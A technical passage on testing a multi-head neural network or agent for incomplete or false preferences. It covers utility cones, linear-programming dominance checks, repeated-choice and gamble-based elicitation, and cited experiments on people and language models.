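$p$ dominates $q$ on the heads but not on the intended functions, so this is a false preference. A rounding error could break the tie on the first head, so it is safer to look for a pair with a small lead on every head. Moving another 0.1 of $p$'s probability from $x_0$ to $x_2$ raises its scores on the heads to 1.2 and 2.0 and leaves its score on (0, 1, 0) at 0.2.

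Comparisons between sure outcomes would not have revealed the fault, because the heads and the intended functions both rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_0$ and leave $x_1$ and $x_2$ incomparable.

Some designers will have a list of ranked pairs instead of utility functions. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) treats each stated comparison as a linear constraint on the utility function. The paper's duality theorem implies that a ranking follows from the list exactly when its difference is a non-negative weighted sum of the listed differences. If the list contains only "$x_1$ is at least as good as $x_0$" and "$x_2$ is at least as good as $x_0$", the listed differences are (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). The difference $p-q$ is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.3), which needs a weight of −0.1 on the first, so ranking $p$ at least as high as $q$ does not follow from the designer's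 list.

### Measuring a near miss

A trained network will almost never pass the test exactly, so it is more useful to measure how close the heads' cone comes to each intended function. Another linear programme finds the weights and constant that minimise $\delta$, the largest gap between the combined heads and the intended function on any outcome. In the example, the closest function to (0, 1, 0) is one third of the first head minus $\tfrac16$, which is $(-\tfrac16,\tfrac56,\tfrac16)$, so $\delta=\tfrac16$.

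We saw earlier that a false preference can lower an intended function's value by at most $2\delta$. If $\delta$ is the smallest possible gap, the duality theorem of linear programming implies that the loss is exactly $2\delta$ for some pair of lotteries. Here the pair is a sure $x_2$ and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of $x_0$ and a one-third chance of $x_1$. The heads score $x_2$ at 1 and 3, and they score the gamble at 1 and $\tfrac13$, so the network prefers $x_2$. But the intended function (0, 1, 0) scores $x_2$ at 0 and the gamble at $\tfrac13$. The designer can decide whether this worst case is tolerable.

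If there are too many outcomes to list, the designer can run the test on a sample of them. Any fault the test finds is real, but a pass applies only to lotteries over the sampled outcomes.

### Repeated choices

Without access to the scores, a single choice reveals little about the network's preferences. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, explains that choosing $x$ from a pair reveals a weak preference for $x$ if preferences are complete, but this inference is no longer straightforward if completeness is not assumed.

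The right test depends on how the agent chooses when no option dominates. If it picks at random, we can repeat the choice and see whether the answer varies. An agent that tosses a fair coin will pick the same option ten times in a row only once in 512 attempts, on average. If it keeps the status quo, we can offer the exchange in both directions, and refusing both shows that it has no strict preference. If it uses a fixed weighting, its choices never reveal a gap in its preferences, so the designer needs to give it a way to abstain.

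Experiments on people have used similar methods. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let subjects postpone a choice between lotteries at a small cost, and concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people skip comparisons between gambles they couldn't rank, then gave them the same comparisons without that option. In the main sample, 39% skipped at least one comparison for this reason, although they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. People violated transitivity far more often when they were forced to choose. They also reversed earlier preferences most often on the questions where others most often said they couldn't rank the gambles.

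That supports treating reversals as a sign of incomparability. But 95% of subjects reversed at least one strict preference, and some of those reversals may have been mistakes. A tester who has a network's scores can check directly whether its reversals occur on the pairs that the heads leave unranked.

### Indecision or indifference?

An agent that accepts either of two options may find them equally good or be unable to compare them. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports an experiment in which 138 people could select several gift-card bundles from each menu, and 71% selected everything on at least one menu. Gerasimou interprets multiple selections as indifference, while Benavoli and colleagues interpret the same kind of data as incomparability, and the selections from a single menu can't show which interpretation is right.

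Eliaz and Ok (2006, *Indifference or indecisiveness?*) showed that choices across several menus can distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. In their approach, an agent is indifferent between two options only if every third option compares the same way with both. The better-paid legal job beats the original one but doesn't beat music, so the agent can't be indifferent between law and music.

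The method relaxes a standard consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose an agent is willing to accept either a legal job or a music job when offered only those two. When a better-paid legal job is added, it is willing to accept only that job or the music job. The standard axiom requires it to accept the original legal job from the larger menu as well, because it has accepted that job when the music job was available. Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom requires this only if the agent has also accepted the original legal job when the better-paid one was available, which it never does.

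This approach assumes that we know every option the agent would accept from each menu, and that the agent accepts exactly the undominated ones under a fixed, transitive preference. It also needs a suitable third option. If law and music were the only options in the world, the method would classify the agent as indifferent between them.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, extend the method to random choices by counting an option as acceptable if the agent ever chooses it. They stress that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient. For example, an agent that picks $x$ over $y$ 99% of the time passes as indifferent between them, though it more plausibly prefers $x$ and sometimes makes mistakes. Many neural networks turn scores into probabilities with a softmax, which gives every option some chance of being chosen,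 so the test, taken literally, would find them indifferent between all options. In practice, a tester has to choose a cut-off, such as treating a choice made at least 95% of the time as a strict preference.

### Improving both options

The small-improvement test can also give a false positive, because an agent with one utility function and random errors can look as if it has incomplete preferences, as Ok and Tserenjigmid show. Suppose a single function scores law 10, music 10.5 and the better-paid legal job 11.1, and the agent chooses reliably only when scores differ by more than 1. It reliably chooses the better-paid legal job over the other one but has no reliable choice between music and either legal job, just like an agent with two heads.

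Improving each option in turn can rule out the explanation that the agent has a single utility function and chooses reliably only when utilities differ by more than 1. If the agent reliably prefers a better-paid legal job to the original one, and a slightly improved musical career to the original one, this explanation implies that each improvement adds more than 1 to utility. The better-paid legal job's lead over the original musical career and the improved musical career's lead over the original legal job must then add up to more than 2, so at least one lead is above 1 and the agent should choose reliably in that pair. An agent with heads for comfort and fulfilment has no reliable preference in either pair, because (8.1, 3) and (4, 7) don't dominate each other, and neither do (4, 7.1) and (8, 3). A single utility function could still produce this pattern if errors were larger between dissimilar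 options.

Similar problems arise with language models. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of items on four tasks. In nearly every case, the choices were too inconsistent to come from a single ranking with independent noise. When one model had to choose whom a runaway car should kill, it picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but had a strong tendency to pick the old woman over the athlete. A statistical model in which each choice follows a ranking drawn at random from several often predicted the choices better.

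Several rankings can be a sign of confusion rather than conflicting values, so these rankings may not be hidden heads. The method also found the equivalent of almost five rankings when one language model judged which of two American cities had more people, even though that question has a right answer.

Asking a language model whether two options are incomparable can't replace these tests. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models read a description of an agent's preferences and almost never answered "can't decide" about pairs that the agent couldn't rank, even when the prompt was in plain language. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most of the models tested, but it recorded each choice as a single token, which leaves little room to indicate that two options are incomparable.

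### Finding the edges with gambles

One can use gambles to measure how much loss on one measure an agent will accept for a gain on another. In the example with three outcomes, suppose an agent holds $q=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and is offered a lottery that raises the chance of $x_2$ by 0.3, taking $t$ of this from $x_1$ and the rest from $x_0$. An agent with the intended preferences reliably accepts only when $t$ is zero. The network with heads (0, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 3) reliably accepts until $t$ reaches 0.1, where its first head is tied. It will therefore give up one unit of probability on $x_1$ for three on $x_2$, and this rate gives the direction of the first head. Repeating the test with $x_1$ and $x_2$ exchanged gives the other head's direction, and with three outcomes these two directions determine the whole cone.

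Halving the range ten times locates the limit to within 0.0003. If the tester repeats each choice ten times, this takes 100 choices per head.

Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, designed a similar test for people, who see lists of choices between lotteries and can defer some of them. The deferred choices give a range of utilities instead of a single value. With more outcomes, a range for each outcome doesn't fully determine the preferences. Suppose every head scores the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. One network has two heads, which score the outcomes $(x, y)$ at (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3). Another has four heads, one for each combination of 0.3 and 0.7. Both networks give a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for each outcome. But an even gamble on $x$ and $y$ scores 0.5 on both heads of the first network and ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 on the second. To tell the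 networks apart, a tester has to offer that gamble or another mixture of $x$ and $y$.

### Choosing the next question

A tester cannot offer every gamble, so choosing informative questions helps. *Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors* (Toffano and Wilson, 2022) studies the case where only a range of possible weights on several criteria is known. Each answer adds a linear constraint on the weights, and linear programming is then used to find which options dominate others under every remaining weighting.

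If comfort has weight $w$ and fulfilment $1-w$, law scores $3+5w$ and music $7-3w$. The scores are equal at $w=0.5$, so a choice between law and music halves the range of possible weights. Asking about the legal job with and without a raise would reveal almost nothing, because the better-paid job is at least as good under every weighting. The system can also leave out options that are never best, such as $c$ in the $a$, $b$, $c$ example.

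Toffano and Wilson connect the value of a question to its setwise max regret, which is the most a person could lose, under any remaining weighting, by choosing only from the options in the question instead of from all of them. If there is also a job at (6, 6), a question that offers only law and music has a setwise max regret of 0.5. The worst case is at equal weights, where law and music each score 5.5 and the other job scores 6. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that Gaussian-process models can also help choose questions, because their predictions come with uncertainty estimates.

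These methods are risky for eliciting a designer's intended set, because they usually assume that the person has one true weighting that the system doesn't yet know. If a designer with no settled weighting has to choose between law and music, the answer will eliminate half of the intended functions, and training on the other half would produce false preferences. The designer should therefore be able to answer "neither", which means that the intended set includes weightings on both sides of 0.5. When a network already exists, it is useful to ask the designer whether they endorse its ranking of a particular pair, such as $p$ and $q$.

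### What choices cannot reveal

Even unlimited observed choices can identify only the utility cone, so they can't show how many utility outputs the network has, how each is scaled or whether a particular one measures comfort.

If nobody knows the intended set, a tester can check only whether the choices are consistent. Gerasimou calculated the smallest number of choices that had to be removed for the rest to fit a single complete ranking, with ties allowed. This number averaged about 11 out of 50 for people and was at least 25 for every one of 10,000 simulated random choosers. A tester could calculate a similar score by using componentwise dominance in place of the single ranking.

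If a network averages its outcome scores and always follows the dominance rule, a perfect score on consistency tests is no evidence that its preferences are the intended ones. A network with the faulty heads (0, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 3) passes as easily as one with the right heads. Consistency tests are more useful for a network that scores whole lotteries directly. A tester can mix each of two ranked lotteries equally with a third and check whether the network still prefers the same one.
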